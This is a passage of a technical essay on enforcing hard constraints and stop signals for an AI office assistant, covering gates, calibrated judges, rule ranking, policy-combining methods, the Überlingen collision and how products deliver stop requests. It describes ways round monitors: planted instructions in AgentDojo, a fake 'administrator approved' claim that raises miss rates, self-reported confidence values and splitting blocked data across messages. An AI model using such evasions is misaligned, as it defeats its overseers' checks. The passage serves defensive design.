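His example is the confirmation rule. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it because a confirmation might follow. If none follows, the money has already been sent. Replacing the payment with a different action would break transparency, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would leave the same problem.

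This result doesn't contradict the one for edit automata, because Ray's definition of transparency counts a delay as interference. The limit therefore matters only when the action can't wait. If the company sends its payments in one batch each evening, the harness could hold them until then and drop any that still lack a confirmation. That would be unacceptable for a payment that has to go out immediately.

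### The office assistant's requirements

Ray's own running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Its rules are almost the same as the owner's: no personal data to unapproved recipients, a daily cap for each recipient, and no sending after the user withdraws permission. Applied to the owner's four requirements, the theory gives these results:

| Requirement | Safety property | Facts the gate needs | Exact enforcement |
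|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on the stop signal | Yes, if it means no new actions | Whether the signal has arrived | Yes |
| At most €5,000 per recipient per day | Yes | Recipient, amount, date and total so far | Yes |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | Yes | Approved list and the meaning of the text | Only the list |
| Finish the task | No | None would be enough | No |

To enforce the stop, the gate stores a single yes-or-no value and refuses every action once it is set. To enforce the cap, it uses the running total from the two-invoice example, with a separate total for each recipient and day. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock, because a model that supplied the date could start a new day whenever it reached the cap. The harness also needs to link accounts that belong to the same recipient, or a supplier with two account numbers would have two totals.

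A rule can be enforced exactly and still not be the right rule. One basic test is whether the rule can ever block anything, and Ray shows that for some rule languages no program can answer this in every case. Two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero are enough to imitate any computer program, so checking whether a rule can block anything becomes as hard as checking whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Caps avoid this problem because their totals only rise, so the exact size of a total no longer matters once it has passed the cap. Recipients also don't affect each other's totals, so a checker only needs to analyse one recipient. A program can therefore answer the question for a class of rules that includes caps and stop signals, though it could still take a long time for complicated rules.

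The rule on personal data is also a safety property, because once a stranger has received a home address, the assistant cannot undo the disclosure. To enforce the rule exactly, a gate would need a perfect detector of personal data. Nobody has one, so the gate has to rely on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

### Misses and false blocks

Ray calls such a classifier a judge. It gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false-block rate, the same trade-off that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured for system prompts.

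For any given miss rate, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate. A theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 identifies the rule that achieves it, which is to block when the available information is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a permitted action. No combination of thresholds and extra processing can do better with the same information, so to improve further the designer needs more information or a judge that makes better use of it.

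Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know where an instruction came from. He took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. For each call, he made two versions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge that receives only the call can't tell the versions apart, so it would rank them correctly half the time. When also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

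A designer can also lose information by converting scores to yes or no too early. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two messages that may refer to a confidential client. A classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. If the gate applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message separately, it treats both as harmless and lets the agent send their contents to an outside service.

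If the two possibilities are independent, the probability that at least one message refers to the client is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate upper bounds that hold whatever the correlation, so their method would block the action here. This approach causes some unnecessary blocking, since the true probability may be 0.45.

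Their bounds are only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate them. They estimate these rates by testing each detector on labelled examples and taking the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the raw failure rate. With no failures in 300 trials, for example, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. They also assume that attackers can't influence the detector's errors, which is a strong assumption for a detector that reads text from untrusted sources.

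### A guarantee for a fallible judge

A designer can use conformal calibration to limit the miss rate without knowing how the judge works. The method requires a collection of known violations. Suppose the owner has 199 messages that break the rule on personal data and wants the gate to miss at most 5% of future violations. The judge scores all 199, and the owner sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new violation resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

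For a run of H actions with an overall risk target of δ, Ray sets the target for each action at δ/H, because the chance that at least one action goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With n known violations, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down

For 20 actions and a 5% target, the owner's 199 messages give k = 0.5, which rounds down to zero. No score is low enough to serve as the threshold, so the gate must block everything. The owner would need at least 399 known violations to avoid this. Calibrating on whole runs instead removes the division by H, but the owner needs whole runs that resemble future ones.

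The guarantee is also an average over possible collections of examples, so the miss rate for a particular threshold may be higher than 5%. It places no limit on false blocks. Most importantly, it depends on future violations resembling the collected ones, and an attacker has reason to craft violations that don't.

Ray's main static test shows that the guarantee can require blocking most or all ordinary requests. He had 23 judges score 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. Given one of each, a judge would rank the attacker's goal as riskier 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge. He calibrated on half the data and tested on the other half, so each threshold depended on only 17 or 18 violations. That is too few for a 5% target, so all 23 gates blocked everything. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but also blocked 78%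 of the ordinary requests.

These results are probably worse than a real gate would achieve, because the judges received short instructions instead of tool calls with their context. On a set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled himself, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and wrongly blocked only 3% of permitted calls. That set may be easier than real traffic. Because the results differ as much as 78% and 3%, the owner has to measure the error rate on the assistant's own messages instead of taking it from someone else's test.

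Ray also tested a simple attack in which he extended each of the 35 attackers' goals with a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. He left the gate's threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The miss rate fell for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though with only 35 examples those falls could be due to chance.

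If an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η at each step, Ray's bound on the risk for the whole run becomes δ + Hη. With a target δ of 5%, H = 20 actions and an η of 5 percentage points, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. A false claim of approval has no effect on the stop signal or the cap, because neither depends on the judge.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

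Another weakness of static tests, even if nobody attacks the judge, is that they treat each proposal as independent of what the gate did before. In a real run, an agent that learns of a block may give up, ask the user or try another way to do the same thing. For example, an assistant that can't send a home address in one message might send the street and the town in two separate messages.

Ray proves that no amount of data from runs without a gate can settle this. Consider two agents whose first proposal is a violation half the time. If that proposal is allowed, the second is always harmless, so the two agents produce identical logs without a gate. After a block, one agent's second proposal is still always harmless, but the other's is a violation half the time. If the judge gives every proposal the same score, the gate can prevent all violations only by blocking both agents' first proposals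 and the more persistent agent's second. On average, it then blocks 1.0 harmless proposals per run for the more persistent agent and 0.5 for the other.

A gate with a memory of what it has blocked can block fewer harmless proposals at the same risk limit. In another small model, Ray gave every retry the same risk score, but a retry after a high-scoring proposal was a violation 60% of the time, compared with 2% after a low-scoring one. With a risk limit of 5%, the best gate with a full memory blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, while the best gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86. Ray invented this model, so the figures show that memory can help, but not how much it would help a real assistant.

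He then ran a real agent, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and another 949 with each of two gates. Each episode combined a user's task with an attacker's planted instruction.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
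| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented 41 attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. In the workspace part of the benchmark, the stricter gate reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3% without preventing any attacks, because none succeeded even without a gate. The milder gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

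Ray reran the 389 episodes from the other three parts of the benchmark and compared each one with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and five succeeded only when it was present. For the milder gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. He takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's course of action.

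The experiment doesn't quite prove this. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the original runs of these 389 episodes, but only 38 did in the repeat. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain the five attacks, though Ray's mathematical argument doesn't depend on them. An agent is also unlikely to carry on exactly as before after the gate has blocked 78% of its calls. The owner should therefore test a gate by running the assistant with it several times per task and counting completed tasks as well as violations.

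### When violations are rare

Attackers planted an instruction in every one of Ray's episodes, but most office work is harmless. Suppose a company runs assistants like this one for many customers, and the assistants propose a million messages, 100 of which would send personal data to an unapproved recipient. Suppose also that the judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted messages. These rates are invented, but much better than those in Ray's AgentDojo tests.

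| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 permitted messages | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only about one block in 12 is correct. The judge is wrong about only a small fraction of permitted messages, but these outnumber violations 10,000 to 1. To make half the blocks correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate by more than 90%.

The gate may still be worth having. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the benefit exceeds the harm if preventing one disclosure matters more than avoiding about 10.5 wrongly blocked messages (1,000/95). Most companies would probably accept that trade-off to prevent the leak of a home address. But a reviewer will find nearly all the blocked messages harmless, and may start to approve them without reading them.

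Checking the approved list first greatly reduces the number of wrongly blocked messages, because the rule covers only unapproved recipients. If 10,000 of the million messages go to unapproved recipients, all 100 violations are among them, so the judge needs to score only those. At the same error rates, it still catches 95 violations but wrongly blocks about 10 messages instead of 1,000. The judge might make more mistakes on these messages than on others, but it would have to do far worse to cancel out the gain.

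The lookup does not stop the five violations that the judge misses. Moving the rule to the top of the interrupt stack would not stop them either, because rank matters only once a check has found a violation. The override can then block the message regardless of what the model writes.

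## Putting constraints in order and settling conflicts

Overrides that can only block don't need to be ranked, as Schneider's result on monitors showed. Order matters when the system must choose between several options, when some rules can permit actions as well as block them, or when one override requires an action that another forbids. A ranking is binding only if no gain on a lower constraint, however large, can justify violating a higher one, and some common ways of writing a ranking don't guarantee this.

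### Weights and strict order

Suppose the office assistant can handle an invoice in two ways. Option A is worth 10 to the owner, on some scale of usefulness, but has a 2% chance of breaching the top constraint. Option B is worth 6 and can't breach it. A weighted sum gives each option a score:

score = value − w × probability of a breach

Here w is the penalty for a breach. With a penalty of 100, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and beats B. At 200 the two tie, and any penalty above 200 selects B. A lexicographic order compares options on the top constraint first and uses lower-priority aims only to break ties. It selects B because B's chance of a breach is 0% and A's is 2%, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

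The figure of 200 holds only for this pair of options. If A were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 49,700 to rule it out. An attacker can exploit this by raising the apparent value of the transfer. For example, a supplier could write that a contract will collapse unless the money arrives today. With a fixed penalty, a high enough value always outweighs the risk.

A finite penalty can reproduce a lexicographic order if task values never differ by more than R and any two unequal breach probabilities differ by at least d. Any penalty weight w above R/d then gives the same choices as the lexicographic order. *SPA* (2025), which trains language models to put harmlessness before helpfulness, uses such a weighted sum and aims to prove that a large enough weight on safety preserves the strict order.

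If two probabilities can be arbitrarily close, no finite weight is large enough to guarantee that a constraint always takes priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the shutdown problem in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. They argue that obeying the button must count infinitely more than the task. Ordinary numbers can't express this because enough copies of a small positive amount always exceed a large one (the Archimedean property). The paper therefore uses lexicographic utilities, lists of numbers that the agent compares entry by entry.

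### A ranking built from weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps ordinary weights and relies on limits to make them binding. Its corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From highest priority to lowest, they are deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible side effects, and the task.

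U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and leave these gaps:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|) α₅

B is the largest absolute value the task score can have, and |c| is in effect the smallest penalty for a side effect. If B is 10 and |c| is 0.1, weights of 700, 500, 410, 400 and 1 satisfy every condition. An agent that acts without waiting for approval scores −1 on deference instead of +1, which lowers its total score by 1,400, while the best possible change in the task score adds only 20. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with a human who can switch the agent off, every optimal agent with such weights waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, and pursues the task only within those limits.

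The proof assumes exact scores, but a real system would have to learn them from data. For that case, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most C × ε, where ε is the planner's error plus four times the largest error in the learned total, and C shrinks as the gaps widen. For the weights above, C is about 0.06. But the weights also multiply any error in a score. If the learned truthfulness score is wrong by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, the total is wrong by 4.1, ε is 16.4 and the limit on the probability of failure is 96%. No choice of weights brings that limit below 40% for an error of that size while |c| is 0.1. The true failure rate could be far lower, but the proof gives little assurance unless the scores are extremely accurate.

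Nayebi's ranking is also part of what the agent maximises, so it is a trained priority. To make it a hard override, the harness would have to score the options and discard the losing ones itself.

### When a tiny risk decides everything

Under a strict order, B would rank above A even if A had only a one-in-a-million chance of a breach and were worth 10,000. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put avoiding deaths strictly first would never drive. Similarly, every message to an unapproved recipient carries some chance that the judge has missed personal data, so an assistant that strictly minimised this chance would send no such messages, and the task would never influence its choices.

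The usual remedy is a tolerance, a margin within which two options count as equal on the higher aim. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who is willing to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest route allows. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build tolerance into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Apart from occasional random moves to explore, their basic procedure for choosing an action runs as follows:

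1. Start with every available action.
2. For each action, estimate the total future reward on the top aim, and discard those that fall short of the best by more than the tolerance τ.
3. Do the same for the next aim, using only the actions that remain, and continue down the list.
4. Pick at random from whatever is left.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, once learning has settled, the tolerance reduces performance on each of the top two aims by at most τ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With a γ of 0.99, the loss can reach 100 times the tolerance, because the agent may give up a little at every step. Small risks also add up for an office assistant. If each of 1,000 actions carries an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. The owner should therefore set the tolerance for a whole day or run, and have the harness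 subtract each action's risk from what is left, as it does with the €5,000 cap.

Learning such a rule is harder than writing it into a harness. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports that one common family of learning methods usually performs very poorly with thresholds. These methods estimate an action's value from the current state alone, but with a threshold, that value also depends on what happened earlier.

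If a tolerance is measured from the lowest-risk option, removing an option the system would not have chosen can also change its choice. Suppose three options have breach risks of 0%, 0.08% and 0.16% and values of 6, 8 and 10, and the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points. The procedure discards the riskiest and selects the option worth 8. If the risk-free option then becomes unavailable, the lowest risk is 0.08%, so the riskiest option falls within the tolerance and the procedure selects it, accepting twice the risk. A fixed limit, such as "never more than 0.1%", avoids this but may exclude every option. Excluding every option is usually acceptable for a hard override, provided the assistant can safely do nothing.

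Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with others in three simulated environments. One was a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. One of their lexicographic learners was the safest algorithm there but earned no reward. Two of their other lexicographic learners earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the algorithms they were compared with.

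In another environment, a car had to cross a junction in dense traffic. Every algorithm crashed about as often as a car driving at random, yet all of them improved their reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on the top aim still improves on the next one. This is the wrong behaviour for an interrupt stack, which should fail closed, meaning that it blocks by default when a checker is missing, slow or in error. For example, if the check for personal data isn't working, the assistant should stop sending mail to unapproved recipients.

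### Combining allow and refuse

The stop signal and the cap need no weights or tolerances, because the harness can establish whether an action breaches them. But a company soon accumulates many rules, some of which allow actions that others refuse, and the harness needs a method for combining the verdicts. Designers of policy languages, which administrators use to write access rules, have standard methods for this. Three come from XACML, an industry standard for access control:

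- Under deny-overrides, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions.
- Under permit-overrides, one permission outweighs any number of refusals.
- Under first-applicable, the harness reads the rules in order, and the first one that matches the request decides.

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, always settles conflicts the same way. Any matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and a request that matches no rule is denied.

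Suppose the owner allows payments to approved suppliers but refuses payments to any account whose details changed in the past week. If the assistant then requests a €2,000 payment to an approved supplier that sent a new account number yesterday, both rules match the request.

| Method | Result if the allow rule comes first | Result if the refuse rule comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Refuse | Refuse |
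| Permit-overrides | Allow | Allow |
| First-applicable | Allow | Refuse |
| Cedar | Refuse | Refuse |

Deny-overrides and Cedar's method suit hard constraints, because nobody can cancel a refusal by adding a permission elsewhere. But the rule's author has to write every exception into the refusing rule, for instance "unless the finance manager has confirmed the new account by phone". Permit-overrides suits cases where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful permission, such as when a doctor needs a patient's records in an emergency. First-applicable makes exceptions easy to write, but one broad permission near the top of the list can disable every rule below it.

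### Agentao: fixed checks before user rules

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source harness that combines two of these methods. A host application, such as an office program, runs the agent inside it and sets the rules. For each tool call, the harness works through the following steps and stops as soon as it reaches a verdict:

1. If the call fails a fixed safety check, refuse it.
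2. If the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something, refuse the call.
3. If the call matches any restriction for the current run, refuse it.
4. Go through the host's own rules in order. The first match allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
5. Go through the rules of the current permission mode in the same way.
6. If nothing has matched, ask a person if the tool's settings require confirmation. Otherwise, allow the call.

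The first three steps can only refuse, so a broad permission among the host's rules can't override their refusals. A host that permits all payments could still forbid them for one run, and the restriction would hold. Plugins, which are add-ons to the harness, can refuse a call or turn a permission into a request for confirmation.

The later steps are less strict. Agentao has a planning mode in which the agent should only think and read, and the mode's rules block file writes. But in the published procedure the harness checks the host's rules first, so a host rule that allows file edits would allow them in planning mode too. A designer who wants the block to be absolute should move it up among the steps that can only deny calls. The last step also allows any call that no rule covers, unless the tool's settings require confirmation. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as failing closed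 when authority is unclear, but this step would let a dangerous tool run if nobody had written a rule for it or set it to require confirmation.

One of Jin and colleagues' examples shows how a rule in the right place can still fail to constrain the model. The harness lets a support agent send a reply to a customer only if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model writes that confidence value itself as an argument in the tool call. A model misled by an attacker could write 0.95 every time, and the harness would let every reply through. Jin and colleagues illustrate the system with three cases but report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how often its verdicts are right.

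### ARM: any layer can refuse

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, presents the Agentic Reference Monitor, or ARM, which combines verdicts more simply. It runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools. Each tool call passes through four layers:

1. Hard boundaries block calls with very long arguments, protected file paths or text that looks like a password or key. They also block a tool after 100 calls in a session, or if its description of the inputs it accepts has changed.
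2. The provenance layer traces where the data in the call came from and blocks the call if any of it came from a source below a set level of trust.
3. Automatic constraints limit inputs that attackers could use to smuggle data out. For example, a field named "comment" or "description" can hold at most 100 characters.
4. The operator's own rules specify which tools the agent may use, how often and with what values.

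A refusal by any layer ends the evaluation, and the call reaches the tool only if all four layers allow it. This is deny-overrides, so the order of the layers affects how fast the check runs and which reason is logged, but not whether the call is allowed. An operator can narrow what the agent may do but can't use the fourth layer to permit something an earlier layer blocks.

This makes ARM's refusals harder to undo than Agentao's, but it also blocks legitimate work. In one of Chinaei's attack scenarios, the agent reads an untrusted email, reformats part of it and tries to send the result to the finance department. The provenance layer blocks the message because its text came from the email. The same rule would stop the office assistant from quoting a supplier's invoice back to the supplier, unless someone had marked the supplier's mail as trusted. A payment would also fail if the reference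 in its "description" field were longer than 100 characters, and the operator would have to change the layer itself to make an exception.

ARM also blocks a call that directly follows a refusal, since the refusal may have revealed something that the agent could pass on. Chinaei acknowledges that this may block harmless calls. Read literally, the published algorithm also counts the blocked call as a refusal, so ARM would block every later call too. The working program may behave differently, but a builder who copies the algorithm should test what happens after a single mistaken refusal.

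ARM blocked all three of the hand-written attacks Chinaei tested it on. A simpler version that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond. Chinaei didn't measure how often ARM blocks harmless calls, which matters more as the number of layers grows.

### The price of another layer

When any layer can refuse, false alarms accumulate. Suppose a stack has five layers, and each wrongly blocks 1% of good actions independently of the others. The share of good actions that at least one layer blocks is

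1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

In a run of 20 good actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. If one refusal locked the session, most of these runs would never finish.

Extra layers also catch more violations. If each layer missed 20% of violations independently, all five would miss only about 0.03%. But layers are rarely independent. If five language models judge the same email, one false claim in it may cause all five to miss a violation, in which case the fifth adds very little protection. Their false alarms would overlap too, so the combined false-alarm rate would fall somewhere between 1% and 4.9%. To decide whether a layer is worth keeping, the owner should count the violations it alone catches and the good actions it alone blocks. A check against stored facts, such as the cap's running total, adds almost no false alarms and is usually worth keeping.

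### Two orders over Lake Constance

Deny-overrides can't settle a conflict in which two overrides require opposite actions and doing nothing is also dangerous. Such a conflict arose on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

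*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs a collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing that killed all 71 people on board. The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one man said that the system was telling them to climb, and another said that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew continued to descend, and the Boeing crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS first instructed the Boeing crew to descend.

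The Tupolev crew had no clear ranking of TCAS and the controller to apply. BFU found that the international and national regulations on TCAS, and the instructions from its manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the manufacturer's guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which pilots could read as putting the controller first. Pilots who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always put it above the controller, according to the pilot-training site Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Crews with different rankings therefore shared the same airspace.

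The aircraft collided because one crew put TCAS first and the other put the controller first. BFU concluded that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, which might also have kept them apart, although the controller's order came too late to guarantee the required distance.

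There was still good reason to give TCAS priority over the controller. TCAS issues paired instructions that work only if both crews follow them, and the controller gave his order without knowing what those instructions would be. In a passage of the BFU report quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Investigation Report May 2004*, the investigators wrote that "only one procedure can be permitted": the crew obeys TCAS at once and reports the manoeuvre to the controller. The controller then knows to stop giving orders that conflict with the manoeuvre.

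In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its rules to give TCAS instructions precedence over the controller's, according to MiGFlug. The change could have come before the Überlingen collision. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001, but the report in which Japan's investigators asked for the same rule came out eleven days after Überlingen.

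Pilots had to apply the new rule, so it was itself a kind of trained priority. In June 2011, an Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to the Swiss investigators' findings, copied into a forum post by Squawk7777 (2013), one crew followed TCAS at first and then the controller.

### Finding conflicts before they happen

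Suppose the owner of the office assistant adds an override for fraud alerts. When the bank reports a suspicious payment, the assistant must immediately ask the bank to recall it. The owner can check this override for conflicts with the others by listing what each one forbids and requires.

| Override | Forbids | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | Every new action | Nothing |
| Daily cap | Transfers above the limit | Nothing |
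| Personal-data rule | Personal data to unapproved recipients | Nothing |
| Fraud alert | More payments to that account | A recall request to the bank |

Two overrides that only forbid actions can't conflict with each other, so the owner needs to check only the fraud alert against the other three. The cap doesn't affect a recall, but the personal-data rule might block one, because the recall request contains the payee's name and the bank may not be on the approved list. The owner can remove this conflict by approving the bank as a recipient, which is better than ranking the two rules because the system can then follow both.

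The stop signal also forbids the recall, so the owner has to decide which takes priority. Letting the recall through might save the money, but it would make the stop button useless to someone who pressed it because the fraud alert itself was malfunctioning. The stop should probably take priority, with a notice on the screen that a recall is outstanding so that someone can phone the bank. As at Überlingen, whoever gave the order that prevails needs to know about the order it overrode.

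Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts. Suppose the assistant must answer every complaint within an hour, a manager must approve each answer, and the assistant may not contact managers at night. The assistant can follow any two of these rules, but not all three if a complaint arrives at 2 a.m. To find such cases, a program can go through every combination of the relevant facts, such as whether it is night or whether someone has pressed stop, and report those in which no course of action satisfies every rule. Ten yes-or-no facts give only 1,024 combinations. For larger sets of rules, a constraint solver can search for conflicts without listing every case, although Ray's result shows that for some rule languages no program can always find the answer.

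These searches cover only the facts the designer thought to include, so the owner should also trigger overrides moments apart in a test system and check which one wins. Timing can matter even when the ranking is clear, because a recall that has already left the harness when the stop arrives will still reach the bank.

### Who may change the order

The model must not be able to change the ranking, so the ranking can't be stored in any file the agent can edit. The people who use the assistant every day shouldn't be able to change it alone either, because refusals delay their work and attackers are most likely to contact them. A sensible arrangement is to let any administrator add a refusal but require a second person's approval to remove one or move it down. Whoever approves the change should rerun the search for conflicts, because a new order can settle one conflict and create another. The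 company should keep the ranking in a single document and derive every manual and prompt from it, so that nobody has to choose between contradictory instructions in an emergency.

ARM also restricts when rules can change. At the start of each session, the operator's rules go into a record that neither the agent nor its tools can alter. If the owner used a similar design for the €5,000 cap, raising the cap for an urgent payment would require him to end the session, change the rule and start again. That takes a few minutes, during which he might notice that the only evidence of urgency is an email from the supplier.

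## Scheduling stop signals in a running agent

The stop signal has the highest priority in the office assistant's stack, but how soon it takes effect depends on what the assistant is doing when the signal arrives and which component reads it. Suppose the owner has asked the assistant to clear out old newsletters, and it is running one tool call that deletes five emails a second for 12 seconds. Just after the call begins, he notices that invoices are disappearing and tells the assistant to stop.

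### Four ways to deliver a stop

The harness can queue the stop order as a message for the model. The model receives it only after the current call has ended and 60 more emails have gone out, and the agent stops only if the model complies.

Alternatively, the stop signal can set a flag, a stored yes-or-no value that the harness reads before each step. This check doesn't depend on the model, but the harness doesn't read the flag until the call returns, so up to 60 more deletions can go through. If the owner presses stop at a random moment during the call, the average is 30.

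The harness can stop the agent sooner by canceling the tool call in progress, but only if the tool supports cancellation. The tool then stops at the next point where its code checks for a cancellation request, perhaps between two deletions.

Finally, something outside the harness can kill the process or withdraw the credentials it uses to log in to the mail account. A kill that takes 0.2 seconds allows one more deletion. A killed process can't clean up, so it may leave a file half written or a payment unrecorded. A kill also can't recall a request that another computer has accepted. If the tool had sent the mail server a single command to delete 60 mails, the server would keep deleting them after the kill. Withdrawing the credentials blocks new requests from every machine that uses them, although some services accept an old login token until it expires.

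| Arrangement | Delay | Further deletions | Left half done | Must the model cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message for the model | Rest of the call, then the model's next decision | 60, or more if the model carries on | The task, between calls | Yes |
| Flag read between steps | Rest of the call | Up to 60 | The task, between calls | No |
| Cancelling the call | Until the tool next checks | 1, if it checks before each mail | The call | No, but the tool must |
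| Kill from outside | 0.2 seconds | 1 | Possibly files and records too | No |

A stop flag is useless if the running agent can't read it. *Interrupt and Resume*, the guide to a small open-source project called Helix Agents, says that version 6 of the project kept its list of running agents in one process's memory, so a stop request that reached a different process returned an error. Version 7 writes the request to stored data instead. A company that runs its harness on several servers should test its stop signal by sending one through a server that isn't running the agent.

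### What current products document

Several products let a user "steer" a running agent by sending it a message. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes this feature for the GPT-6 models. Acceptance means only that the system has queued the message. The message doesn't cancel tools that have started or undo earlier actions. If the model's reply needs a tool result or an approval from the application, the message waits for that too. GitHub describes steering for its Copilot agent as "best-effort". If the agent has already committed to a tool call, the message takes effect after that call.

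OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how the harness handles several calls requested together. When the calls run in sequence, it checks for new messages before each call except the first, and skips the remaining calls if a message is waiting. When they run in parallel, it skips none. Suppose the assistant requests five of the 12-second deletion calls and the owner types an order during the first. His order saves 240 mails if the calls run in sequence, because the harness skips the last four, but none if they run in parallel.

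OpenClaw's browser interface also has a "Send now" link, which interrupts running tools that support interruption, without ending the run. The link isn't available for commands the agent has put in the background. If the agent is waiting for such a command, the link ends the wait, but the command keeps running.

According to OpenClaw, a typed request to stop doesn't confirm that anything has stopped, whereas its stop commands report the actual outcome. An owner of any product should check whether its acknowledgement of a stop request means that the work has ended.

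In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, a program can stop an agent by calling interrupt(). The result then includes a reason such as "aborted_tools". Output the agent had already produced stays in a buffer, and a program that doesn't clear it will read it as the answer to its next request. Messages waiting for the agent can also remain queued. According to HexDocs' *ClaudeAgentSDK.InterruptReceipt*, which documents a version of the kit for another programming language, they will still run unless the program cancels them. If the owner had queued "then pay the second invoice", stopping the deletions could start the payment. OpenClaw's "/stop" avoids this by clearing the queue.

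AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent* describes a harness that can stop an agent while the model or a tool is running, and that leaves the context consistent so the conversation can resume. A consistent context doesn't guarantee that the tool left nothing half done. For example, the transcript can correctly record that a call to send emails was cancelled when half of them have already been sent.

To stop OpenClaw from outside, a user has to stop the Gateway, the process that hosts the agent. All Things How, a technical guide site, warns that people often confuse stopping the Gateway with "/stop", which only ends the agent's current session. As a check, it notes that a stopped Gateway should refuse connections, so if something still answers, another process is listening.

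### Interrupting a model mid-thought

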